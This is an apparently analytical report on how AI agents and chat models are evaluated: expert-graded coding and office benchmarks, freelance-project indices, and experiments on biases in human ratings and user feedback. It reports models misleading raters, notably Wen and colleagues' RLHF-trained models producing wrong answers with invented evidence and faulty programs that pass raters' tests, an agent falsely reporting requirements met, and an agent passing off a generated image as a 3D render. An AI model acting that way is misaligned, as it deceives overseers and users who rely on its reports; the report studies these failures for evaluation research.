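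Each task's author tested the criteria by trying to get a good score with a deliberately bad solution, then writing a valid solution unlike the expected one to see whether it would fail. Lu and colleagues report an 81% reduction in errors, but describe it in one place as fewer false positives than a rival benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and in another as fewer false positives and false negatives than other leading benchmarks. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also makes the criteria hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed an updated version in *FrontierCode 1.1* and gave the verdict "Not enough info".

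Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, introduced larger tasks from 55% more projects, with 43% more blockers. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, meaning whether the agent meets unstated requirements that it should infer. For example, if the task describes a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 (%) | Score on version 1.1 (%) | Drop (points) |
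|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3 | 47.0 | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9 | 50.0 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3 | 43.9 | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

The new version separates the models much more clearly. The gap between the highest and lowest scores in the table grew from 11 points to 28. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2.

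The average score equals the share of patches that clear every blocker multiplied by the average score of those patches, so it is not an acceptance rate. Because no patch can score more than 100%, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's patches cleared every blocker. If those patches scored 80% on average, the share would be 57%.

FrontierCode's standard may also be higher than the one maintainers usually apply. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, often because Cognition's reviewers had found subtle faults in that patch. In one case, an automated audit found a security hole in the merged code. Scores for human contributors under the same criteria would make the models' results easier to interpret, as the 68% did in METR's study.

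### Office work and freelance projects

OpenAI's GDPval extends expert grading to 44 occupations, chosen from the sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Epoch AI describes GDPval's 1,320 tasks as real work products, such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. An expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled deliverables, one from a model and one from a human professional, and ranks them, with ties allowed. GDPval mainly tests how well models produce a file from a self-contained request, and much less how well agents work through a long job.

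*GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses the 70.9% win-or-tie rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Because this rate includes ties, it is closer to parity than it looks. If a model and a professional were equally good and graders called 20% of the comparisons ties, each would win 40%, and the model would win or tie 60%.

The graders also disagree with each other. In OpenAI's original study, experts agreed on about 71% of comparisons. Presentation affects their choices. GPT-5 tended to lose because of its formatting, and instructions that reduced formatting faults, together with other changes to its set-up, raised its win rate by about five points. Formatting is a legitimate part of the quality of a client presentation, but a grader short of time may also notice a badly formatted table sooner than a wrong total.

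More recent GDPval results are mostly Elo ratings, which come from chess and work much like the Bradley–Terry model. On GDPval-AA, a version run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. On the usual Elo scale, a 10-point lead means an expected score of only 51% against the lower-rated model. These ratings can't be converted into a win rate against professionals, so they don't update the 70.9%.

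The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gives agents whole freelance projects, including 3D models, architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours of professional work and $200. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index has 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, and evaluators ask whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

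*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published by the Center for AI Safety in July 2026, reports the latest results. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The highest rate was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test.

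Some of the increase came from a better set-up. Each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, against $50 for the others, because its tokens cost more. Even so, a client would have rejected all three examples of Fable 5's work that the Center for AI Safety displays.

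### Why the success rates are so far apart

GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of GDPval comparisons and succeeded on 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects.

GDPval's win rate can differ from an acceptance rate partly because graders answer a different question for each. The win rate measures how a model's work compares with one professional's, whereas an acceptance rate measures how often the work reaches a fixed standard. A model's market survey can therefore win even if a client would send both surveys back, and a usable survey can lose because the professional's is slightly better.

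The Remote Labor Index partly combines two standards. The Center for AI Safety describes the index's success rate as the share of projects that a paying client would accept, and also as the share where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. An animation that is plainly worse than the professional's but good enough for a small firm's website would meet only the first standard.

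The kind of work probably matters more. Epoch AI describes the Remote Labor Index as multimedia projects that take people several days, whereas GDPval consists of office files, which language models produce relatively easily. Project length alone is a poor explanation, because agents did no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that had taken the professionals longer. Agents still can't transcribe music, which a trained musician does quickly, but they can finish some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours.

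A study at Epoch AI better isolates the effect of the question because the work being judged stays the same. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the organisation gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. It judged the results by the standards it sets for its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. But the organisation's answer to whether they could replace its staff was "not yet". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that newer models were tested in November and none met the employee standard.

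Partial marks and a pass mark can both be useful. An employer deciding whether to have a model write first drafts would care about the 65%, while one hoping to publish its work unread would care that no model met the standard. Both results come from only 11 tasks from one employer, so neither can be generalised to office work as a whole.

### Advice about health

Two prominent studies of health advice from 2025 tested chat models, not agents. For OpenAI's HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote criteria for marking replies to 5,000 conversations, and GPT-4.1 applied them. As in FrontierCode, the professionals contributed their judgement mainly by writing the criteria. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's marks with physicians' marks in seven areas, such as emergencies. In five, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians more than an average physician agreed with the others. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 can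 mark replies well, but it also means that physicians often disagreed about whether a reply met a written criterion.

*Between Help and Harm* defined six kinds of mental health crisis and used an expert-designed procedure to rate whether three chat models' replies to people in crisis were appropriate. The models usually responded well when a person stated the danger openly. They did worse when the signs were indirect, and often used stock phrases that ignored the person's circumstances. A reply that gives a helpline number in answer to a hint about suicide is relevant, and may be adequate as information, but can still be inappropriate if it sounds impersonal. Raters need clinical knowledge to recognise some of these failures. The study does not show how an agent would behave if it could also book an appointment or contact a relative.

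### The price of an expert's opinion

Professionals find faults that are hard to write a test for. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. The picture it supplied looked good but came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and untextured. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software.

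This is also why such grading is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built a model judge to open and inspect the files, and adjusted it until the overall success rate it gave earlier agents matched the human evaluators'. On newer agents, it passed far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with the 6.25% that human evaluators had passed.

The time that grading takes limits how many experts a study can use. Maintainers spent more than 6,000 hours on the first FrontierCode, at 40 hours per task. Cognition can reuse their criteria for every new model, whereas the Remote Labor Index needs people to evaluate up to 240 more projects for each one. METR had only four maintainers, two of whom were the sole reviewers for their projects. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The pytest patches may have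 been worse, or the project's one maintainer may have been stricter. The study can't separate these explanations, though having several maintainers review the same patches would have helped.

METR acknowledges that, even with the author's identity hidden, the maintainers could have recognised human patches that their projects had already merged, or guessed from a patch's style that a model had written it. If they recognised the merged patches and were more inclined to accept them, the 68% would be too high and the models' adjusted scores too low. Seeing several patches for the same problem could also have made the maintainers harsher or more lenient, but METR found no sign of this.

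The studies also remove much of what normally happens after someone submits work. The maintainers in METR's study reviewed old problems without their usual automatic checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. But the models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and try again. Opus 4.8 could probably have corrected its printing of warnings after a single comment.

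The time needed to make a product usable may be a better measure of its value than a yes-or-no judgement of whether it is acceptable. In METR's 2025 study, reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. None of these patches was acceptable as submitted, so a yes-or-no judgement would treat them all as worthless. The estimates were rough and left out the time a maintainer would spend finding the faults, which could cancel much of the saving.

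## Experiments on what changes a person's rating

People rate the same language model differently depending on how long they wait for its reply and what they have heard about it. Confident wording also makes them overlook errors. Many of the measured effects are small, but many differences between competing agents are small too, so the effects can change which agent is rated higher.

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assign people to conditions that differ in one respect, such as response delay. Most of these experiments used chat models, and the few that used agents were small.

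### Waiting for a reply

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) made 240 American adults wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every reply. Everyone used GPT-4o, and the rest of the text appeared at the same speed for all of them. About half the participants did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan. The others did advice tasks, such as improving an email to a friend who wanted to become an artist. After three tasks, each participant rated the replies as a whole on seven qualities, from 1 to 7.

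People who waited 2 seconds for a reply rated its thoughtfulness 5.76 on average, compared with 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Average usefulness ratings were 6.19 after 2 seconds and 6.44 after 9. These differences are small, at about 0.3 standard deviations. For usefulness, only the difference between 2 and 9 seconds was statistically significant, although Tan and colleagues summarise the 2-second replies as seeming less useful than both slower ones. Delay had no significant effect on ratings of relevance, clarity, understanding, trust or whether the replies met expectations.

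With seven ratings, there is also a fair chance that one will differ by luck. The p-value, which is the probability of differences at least this large if delay had no effect, was 0.007 for thoughtfulness and 0.028 for usefulness. A strict correction for this multiplies both by seven, giving 0.049 and 0.20, so only thoughtfulness stays below the usual threshold of 0.05, and barely.

Tan and colleagues asked the 140 participants who had noticed a delay how it affected them. About 45% said it made little or no difference, and 31% thought the AI was thinking or processing. Fourteen percent considered the wait acceptable if the reply was good, and the same share suspected a technical problem, such as a lost internet connection. Only 7% described frustration, anxiety or distraction.

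The people who thought the AI was deliberating were mistaken, because the software was only delaying the text. Some of the difference in ratings could still reflect better replies. Twelve participants, seven of them in the 20-second group, said they had changed how they used the assistant, for example by putting more information into each prompt. Nobody scored the replies independently, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from better replies and how much from people judging the same quality of work differently.

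Older research generally found that delay was harmful. Tan and colleagues cite experiments in which waits of 8 or 9 seconds increased strain and frustration, and others in which people preferred the faster of two search pages with identical content. In a 2014 study of data exploration, adding half a second to each action reduced the number or quality of people's observations. These results are compatible with the new ones, because someone can dislike waiting and still think better of the answer. Delay is also less informative on a search page than in a conversation, where people may take a pause as a sign of thought. Users of image generators have also taken slowness as a sign of thought, and sometimes rated slower results higher even though the content was identical.

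A 20-second chat delay is a poor guide to agent runs that last minutes. Participants sent five or six prompts on average, so even the slowest group waited only about two minutes in total in a 25-minute session. They watched a pulsing cursor with no progress messages, and they had no deadline. The agent in the lamp example took 95 seconds, nearly five times the longest delay tested, and a person using such an agent can often watch its steps or do something else. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), participants found Anthropic's Computer Use agent far slower than searching by hand, and that slowness could easily outweigh any impression of careful thought. The experiment shows that delay can affect how people rate the work itself, but not whether a ten-minute run would raise or lower the rating.

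### What people have heard about the model

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested the effect of a model's reputation with 162 people and six models, three GPT and three Claude. Each participant first read a page giving a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of them read about the model they would use, a third about a stronger one (for example, GPT-5 before using GPT-3.5) and a third about a weaker one.

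Participants used the model to recreate a picture, write to an employer about a sales job and invent funny phrases from sets of letters. They had to spend at least five minutes on each task, and the best entry earned $10. Before and after the session, they rated the model's usefulness and ease of use on a five-point scale and its intelligence on a seven-point scale.

Before using a model, people who had read a description of a stronger one rated it 4.21 on average for usefulness and ease of use, while those who had read a description of a weaker one rated it 3.96. The averages for intelligence were 5.46 and 4.79. Morabito and colleagues report that using the model narrowed these gaps but didn't close them. They give significance tests only for the gaps before use, so the size of the lasting effect is uncertain. But the design made a lasting gap harder to find. The strongest models couldn't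 be oversold, so people who read exaggerated descriptions used weaker models on average. If ratings had depended only on the models' real capability, this group should have given lower ratings after use.

GPT-5 scored everyone's final submissions from 1 to 5 on four criteria for each task, such as how amusing and coherent the phrases were. Each step up in model capability raised the overall score by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up in the description, from too modest to accurate or from accurate to exaggerated, raised it by 0.14 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. So the description changed what people thought of the model without clearly changing the quality of what they produced with it.

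Expecting a stronger model did change how people worked. On the letters task, people with that expectation sent more messages, but shorter ones, and their submissions were closer to the model's own wording. If an agent takes instructions during a run, a user's expectations could therefore affect the trajectory as well as the rating.

Morabito and colleagues also make the stronger claim that users' ratings measure how well their expectations were managed at least as much as the model's capability. They found almost no relationship between participants' performance and changes in their ratings. Ratings rose mainly when people felt the model had met their expectations, or when they had become more confident in working with it. However, saying that a model exceeded expectations is very close to saying that one's opinion of it improved, so a strong relationship between the two is unsurprising.

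The performance scores were also noisy, which makes any relationship with them look weaker. Three members of the research team's lab scored 54 submissions for each task without knowing which model or description a participant had been given. Their scores correlated with each other at only 0.30 on average. GPT-5's scores also correlated with the average of all three at 0.30, which Morabito and colleagues treat as equivalent to human agreement. But by the earlier formulas, another person's scores should correlate with that average at about 0.41, so GPT-5 was probably a worse scorer than a fourth person would have been. It did better than that on the pictures and worse on both writing tasks.

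### Confident wording and persuasive errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers, who couldn't see these instructions, marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully labelled 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in assertive answers than in cautious ones.

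In one comparison, crowdworkers thought that the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found that they contained fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false. Tone and length are hard to study separately because an instruction to change one often changes the other. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels may not have been perfectly impartial. Still, raters could plausibly make the same mistake with a customer-service agent that admits uncertainty, and give it a lower score for accuracy.

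Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers that belonged to a different request. Crowdworkers correctly rated these as less relevant, but also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though neither depends on the request. People seem to form a general opinion of an answer that affects their other ratings. Separate scores for relevance, adequacy and appropriateness may therefore be less independent than they appear.

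Errors can be persuasive for reasons other than a confident tone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people, or an automatic substitute for them, would approve of. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Paid raters then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. The raters had 3 minutes to judge an answer and 10 to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests.

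| What raters judged | Wrong outputs approved before training (%) | Wrong outputs approved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Answers, trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy. Their wrong answers became more consistent and came with more convincing invented evidence, and their faulty programs often passed every test the raters wrote. Raters spent an average of 558 seconds on each program from the trained model, compared with 540 before training, and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort doesn't explain why the faulty programs passed.

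Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, dispute that ordinary training would have this effect. They found that the reward system for the question-answering task never received the passage, and that the model usually received too little of it to work out the answer. When they repaired one of the three experiments, using a newer model, the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but they didn't repeat the human ratings. Their criticism therefore weakens the explanation of where the persuasive errors came from, but not the finding that people approved those errors more often.

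### Seeing the agent's steps

Showing raters the agent's steps might help them catch persuasive errors, but few experiments have tested this. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on in-car assistants, cites one on the effects of progress reports during multi-step tasks. The most detailed evidence comes from three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

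In the first study, people used the agent themselves. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. The agent's steps were on the screen, but many people found them long and repetitive, and some read only the result.

The third study compared two displays of finished runs. The ordinary display showed all the agent's steps and screenshots. The new one added highlights, links, a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. Each participant judged four runs with each display, and the agent's answer was wrong in half of the runs. Participants judged 73% of the runs correctly with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one.

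The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The small improvement came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary display. Their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The checklist may have caused this, because the researchers filled it in from the agent's account, so the display showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

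Participants in the second study often excused a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a checklist, although the tasks also differed. All these percentages are rough because so few people took part. Participants could also see the full list of steps in every condition, so the studies don't measure how much raters gain from seeing the steps at all.

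### How a comparison can reverse

Suppose two agents handle lamp exchanges. With the same delay, customers would rate agent A at 6.2 for usefulness and agent B at 6.1. But A starts its reply after 2 seconds and B after 9. If the longer wait adds 0.25 to B's rating, as in Tan and colleagues' experiment, B scores 6.35 and appears better. The ranking reverses whenever the worse agent's advantage from delay, reputation or style is larger than the better agent's real lead.

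Adding more raters doesn't remove a bias they share. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference between the agents is about 0.13 with 100 raters for each, so B's lead of 0.15 could easily be chance. With 1,000 raters for each, the standard error is 0.04, and the evaluator would be confident in the wrong ranking.

Success rates can reverse too. Let *c* be the share of runs that are correct and *f* the share of wrong runs that raters approve. If raters approve every correct run, then

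approved share = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

Suppose A is right more often than B, but B's errors are more persuasive. For wrong runs, this example uses the approval rates that Wen and colleagues measured for programs before and after training.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct runs | 60% | 50% |
| Share of wrong runs that raters approve | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Wrong runs approved, as a share of all runs | 11.8% | 24.0% |
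| Reported success rate | 71.8% | 74.0% |

B appears to lead by about 2 percentage points when it is actually 10 points worse.

### Possible remedies

Hiding the agents' names from raters (blinding) should reduce the effect of reputation. Morabito and colleagues recommend either blinding or measuring raters' expectations with a short questionnaire, so that an evaluator can allow for those expectations. But they consider it an open question whether blinding helps, because people may recognise a model from its output. Blinding also doesn't stop persuasive errors from misleading raters. Wen and colleagues' raters were misled even though they didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

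Evaluators can equalise delay fairly easily. Tan and colleagues' software held back each reply until the intended time, and the same method would work for two chat agents. For longer runs, it would be simpler to show raters finished recordings so that nobody has to wait. Either method removes differences in delay from the rating, though none of these experiments tested whether this makes rankings more accurate. Customers may still care about speed, so the evaluator should separately record how long each agent takes.

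Random order prevents one agent from always going first, when raters are fresh, or last, when they are tired. It spreads these effects evenly across the agents but doesn't remove them. Morabito and colleagues always gave their tasks in the same order, with the letters task last. The descriptions had the largest effect on behaviour in that task, but the researchers can't tell whether this was because the task was more open-ended or because the effect had built up during the session.

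More time would probably help raters in some cases. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering task, raters had only three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had produced the correct answers, so careful readers could find them. However, Wen and colleagues didn't compare time limits, and their programming raters made more mistakes on the trained model's work despite spending longer on it. What raters check also matters. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether the screenshots matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

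Attention checks are a weak safeguard against these biases. Hosking and colleagues used answers to the wrong request as a check, and crowdworkers rated these below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. Nearly all the crowdworkers were therefore paying attention, but a confident tone still misled them. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several examples and trained raters, but they didn't test whether these would help.

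An evaluator can also estimate how often errors get past the raters by including runs with known faults. If raters approve a share *a* of all runs, rearranging the earlier formula gives

*c* = (*a* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

For agent B, this gives (0.740 − 0.479) / (1 − 0.479) = 0.50, its true success rate. The evaluator has to estimate *f* separately for each agent from that agent's own errors, because applying one average value to both would still leave B ahead.

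## Ratings given by users of deployed agents

Ratings from people who use an agent for their own work can reveal preferences that benchmarks miss. But most users never leave a rating, and those who do can only judge what they notice. In the main study of a coding agent, only about 5% of sessions had a rating. The study's method for filling in the missing ratings probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

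### Stars after each stretch of work

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) introduced PULSE, a method for comparing versions of an agent by how satisfied its users are. They applied it to OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, across more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users.

In OpenHands, a user types a command and the agent works on it. When the agent stops, the chat window asks the user to rate the agent's performance from one to five stars, so each rating applies to a specific job. If a user rated several jobs in one session, the researchers averaged the ratings.

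Each test compared two versions of the agent. The software randomly assigned one version to each new conversation and kept using it if the user returned to that conversation. One person could therefore use both versions in different conversations. Each test ran for two to three weeks and collected at least 150 rated sessions per version. Two tests changed the language model, one showed users the agent's plan as a task list, and one changed how soon the agent summarised the earlier part of a long conversation.

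Users rated 1,747 sessions, giving an average of 4.07 stars. With so few ratings, an ordinary comparison of averages has a wide margin of error, so Chen and colleagues tried to extract information from the unrated sessions.

### Filling in the missing ratings

They first trained a statistical model to predict a session's rating from 15 features. These include the number of messages the user sent, whether their tone was positive or negative, whether the agent seemed to misunderstand them, and whether anyone pushed the code (uploaded it to the project's shared copy). The PARADISE model similarly predicted satisfaction from logs of spoken dialogue systems in the 1990s.

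The researchers didn't simply treat the predictions as ratings. They used prediction-powered inference, a method that starts from the real ratings and adds a correction:

estimated satisfaction = mean real rating + λ × (mean prediction for unrated sessions − mean prediction for rated sessions)

Suppose one version of the agent has 150 rated sessions with an average of 4.10 stars. The model predicts an average of 4.00 for those sessions and 3.90 for 3,000 unrated ones, so the rated sessions seem to have gone slightly better than the rest. If λ is 0.5, the estimate becomes 4.10 + 0.5 × (3.90 − 4.00) = 4.05. The researchers do the same for the other version and subtract one estimate from the other.

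The correction uses only the difference between two averages of predictions, so a constant error, such as always predicting half a star too low, cancels out. The multiplier λ depends on how closely the predictions track the real ratings, and it falls to about zero if the predictions don't track them at all.

| Change to the agent | Difference in satisfaction, ratings only (%) | Difference with predictions added (%) |
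|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9 (−4.0 to 11.8) | 5.0 (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5 (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9 (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| No plan shown to plan shown | 5.3 (−0.3 to 10.9) | 3.1 (1.4 to 4.9) |
| Timing of memory summaries | 3.2 (−4.7 to 11.0) | 5.8 (−1.6 to 13.2) |

The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. For the two Claude models, the interval from real ratings alone ran from −3.95% to 11.78%, so the newer model could have been worse. With predictions added, it ran from 1.99% to 8.06%, which excludes zero. Across the four tests, the intervals shrank by 39.5% on average. (The paper's text gives the Claude difference as 5.86%, but 5.0% is the figure at the middle of the interval.)

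### Why the gain looks too large

The benefit of this method depends on the correlation *r* between predictions and real ratings, as *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) also notes. When unrated sessions far outnumber rated ones and λ has its best value, the interval's width is multiplied by about √(1 − *r*²). This formula gives the narrowing to expect from each of the three kinds of predictor that Chen and colleagues tried.

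| Predictor | Correlation with ratings | Expected narrowing (%) | Reported narrowing, Claude 3.7 against Claude 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.24 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.27 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 4 | 61.5 |

Only logistic regression behaves as expected. The main results use the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Narrowing the interval by 61.5% would require a correlation of about 0.92. Chen and colleagues explain that the gain varies between tests because the predictor suits some sets of sessions better than others. That could explain some variation, but hardly a jump from 0.29 to 0.92.

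A likelier explanation is that the random forest had learned from some of the same ratings it was later used to predict. Random forests can come close to memorising their training data, so their predictions for those sessions would look far more accurate than for new ones. The interval would then be too narrow. Logistic regression memorises much less, which would explain why its gain matches the theory. The correlations in the table don't have this problem, because the researchers calculated them on sessions held back from training.

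If the true narrowing was about 4%, the intervals for the comparison between the two Claude models and for showing the plan would both still include zero. Users may well have preferred the newer Claude, but these ratings are not enough to show it. The result for GPT-5 is more reliable because it was significant with real ratings alone.

### Users against benchmarks

Chen and colleagues sorted the sessions into seven kinds of task and matched each kind to a benchmark. GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven kinds of task.

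| Kind of task | GPT-5's lead in user ratings (%) | GPT-5's lead on the benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing failed automatic builds and tests | 24.1 | 28.9 |
| Fixing problems in existing code | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Writing tests | 4.0 | 21.8 |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6 | −0.8 |
| Fixing vaguely described problems | −6.1 | 15.8 |
| Research | −7.8 | 14.6 |
| Writing programs from scratch | −17.9 | 19.0 |

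Users and benchmarks favoured the same model on four kinds of task and different models on three, but these counts overstate the disagreement because some groups had as few as 35 ratings. The margin of error from real ratings was about 6 points in the overall comparison, and it would be roughly 13 with 35 ratings per model. On that basis, only the first and last rows show a clear preference among users.

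The paper also reports a negative correlation between the two columns, −0.18 in its table and −0.11 in its text, but the seven pairs of numbers in the table give a correlation of about +0.30. Seven points are too few to tell whether users' ratings rise or fall with benchmark scores, since a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.9. The table does contain one large disagreement, on writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 did much better on the benchmark but much worse in users' ratings.

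That disagreement is plausible. A benchmark of this kind gives the agent a complete specification and no further input, whereas a person starting a new program often works out what they want along the way. An agent that does well on the benchmark may therefore frustrate that person.

### Whether GPT-5 was simply slower

GPT-5 ran at high reasoning effort, which usually makes a model take longer. Chen and colleagues kept the rest of the agent the same, but they report neither waiting times nor any adjustment for them. The two models cost nearly the same per conversation ($2.97 for GPT-5 and $3.05 for Claude), but cost is a poor guide to speed. Users may therefore have rated GPT-5 lower because of its work, its slowness or both. The laboratory evidence doesn't establish which, because it concerns chat delays of up to 20 seconds.

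This may not matter much to a company choosing which model to offer, because its customers will experience the same delay and the rating should include their impatience. It matters more to a developer who wants to know whether GPT-5 writes worse code, or whether a lower reasoning setting would have pleased users more.

Speed could also explain some of the behaviour that Chen and colleagues treat as signs of dissatisfaction. In rated sessions, users sent an average of 13.5 messages to GPT-5 and 19.2 to Claude, and 45% of GPT-5 sessions included a code push, compared with 61% of Claude sessions. The researchers conclude that people gave up on GPT-5 earlier, but users also send fewer messages when each reply takes longer or when the agent needs less correcting.

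Some other figures fit the last explanation. GPT-5's sessions had fewer signs that the agent had misunderstood the user (18% against 28%) or left the work incomplete (35% against 46%). However, a language model found these signs by reading the users' messages, so people who wrote less had fewer opportunities to complain. Recording how long each job took would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

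### Who leaves a rating

Nearly 1,000 of the 15,000 users rated at least one session. Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions on all 15 features and found only one moderate difference: users had sent more messages in the rated sessions. A randomly chosen rated session would have more messages than a randomly chosen unrated one about two-thirds of the time. The other differences were small, including those in tone and in how often the agent failed.

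This is reassuring but not conclusive. Prediction-powered inference assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population, and the difference in messages shows that this isn't quite true. The features also can't capture everything about users who leave no rating, since someone who quits in disgust after two messages looks much like someone who got what they needed.

Missing ratings distort a comparison most when the chance of a rating being missing depends on both the agent and the user's satisfaction. Suppose a shop tests two agents in 1,000 conversations each. Agent A satisfies 80% of customers and agent B satisfies 70%. With either agent, 5% of satisfied customers leave a rating. Dissatisfied customers of A also leave a rating 5% of the time, but B is so slow that most of its dissatisfied customers leave before the rating prompt appears, and only 2% rate it. About 85% of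 B's ratings would then come from satisfied customers, compared with 80% of A's, so B would look better even though it satisfies fewer customers.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied customers | 800 | 700 |
| Satisfied customers who leave a rating | 40 | 35 |
| Dissatisfied customers who leave a rating | 10 | 6 |
| Satisfied share of those who leave a rating | 80% | 85% |

B now looks better. If dissatisfied customers had been as likely to respond after using A as after using B, the measured shares of satisfied customers might still have been wrong, but A would have stayed ahead. Random assignment can't prevent this reversal, because the customers who respond can differ between the agents even when the two full groups are similar. The shop could check for it by offering a small payment to a random sample of customers who gave no rating and comparing their answers with the ratings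 it already has.

A few people also contributed a large share of the OpenHands ratings. About 87% of raters rated only one session, which implies that the remaining 130 or so rated about half of all the sessions that received ratings. Twenty ratings from one person provide less information than one rating from each of 20 people, so intervals that treat every session as independent will be somewhat too narrow.

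### What the stars are related to

Users were slightly more likely to push the agent's code in sessions they rated higher, with a correlation of 0.117 between a session's rating and whether it included a push. The relationship is unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for only 1.4% of the variation in ratings. A push is also an imperfect sign of good work, because a user who only wanted an explanation has nothing to push, and a user who pushes unfinished code may plan to fix it by hand.

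Chen and colleagues also read 20 sessions with low ratings and found repeated concrete failures, such as failed tests and missing software components, and users who grew more frustrated as they tried to recover. The low ratings in this sample therefore reflected problems in the agent's work and not only the users' moods.

Model judges predicted users' star ratings poorly. Three of them read the full record of each session, and their predictions correlated with the users' ratings at 0.14 to 0.23. The random forest did only a little better, at 0.29. The judges also predicted lower ratings than users gave, and OpenAI's o3 rarely predicted five stars. Lower predictions alone wouldn't reduce the correlation, so the judges also ranked the sessions differently from users.

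Some of this weakness may come from the ratings. Only one person rated each session, so nobody knows how reliable the star ratings are or how strongly any measure could correlate with them. Users also judge a session against expectations that the record doesn't contain.

### Arenas where people bring their own tasks

In a typical public arena, a visitor submits a task, two anonymous models attempt it, and the visitor votes for the better result.

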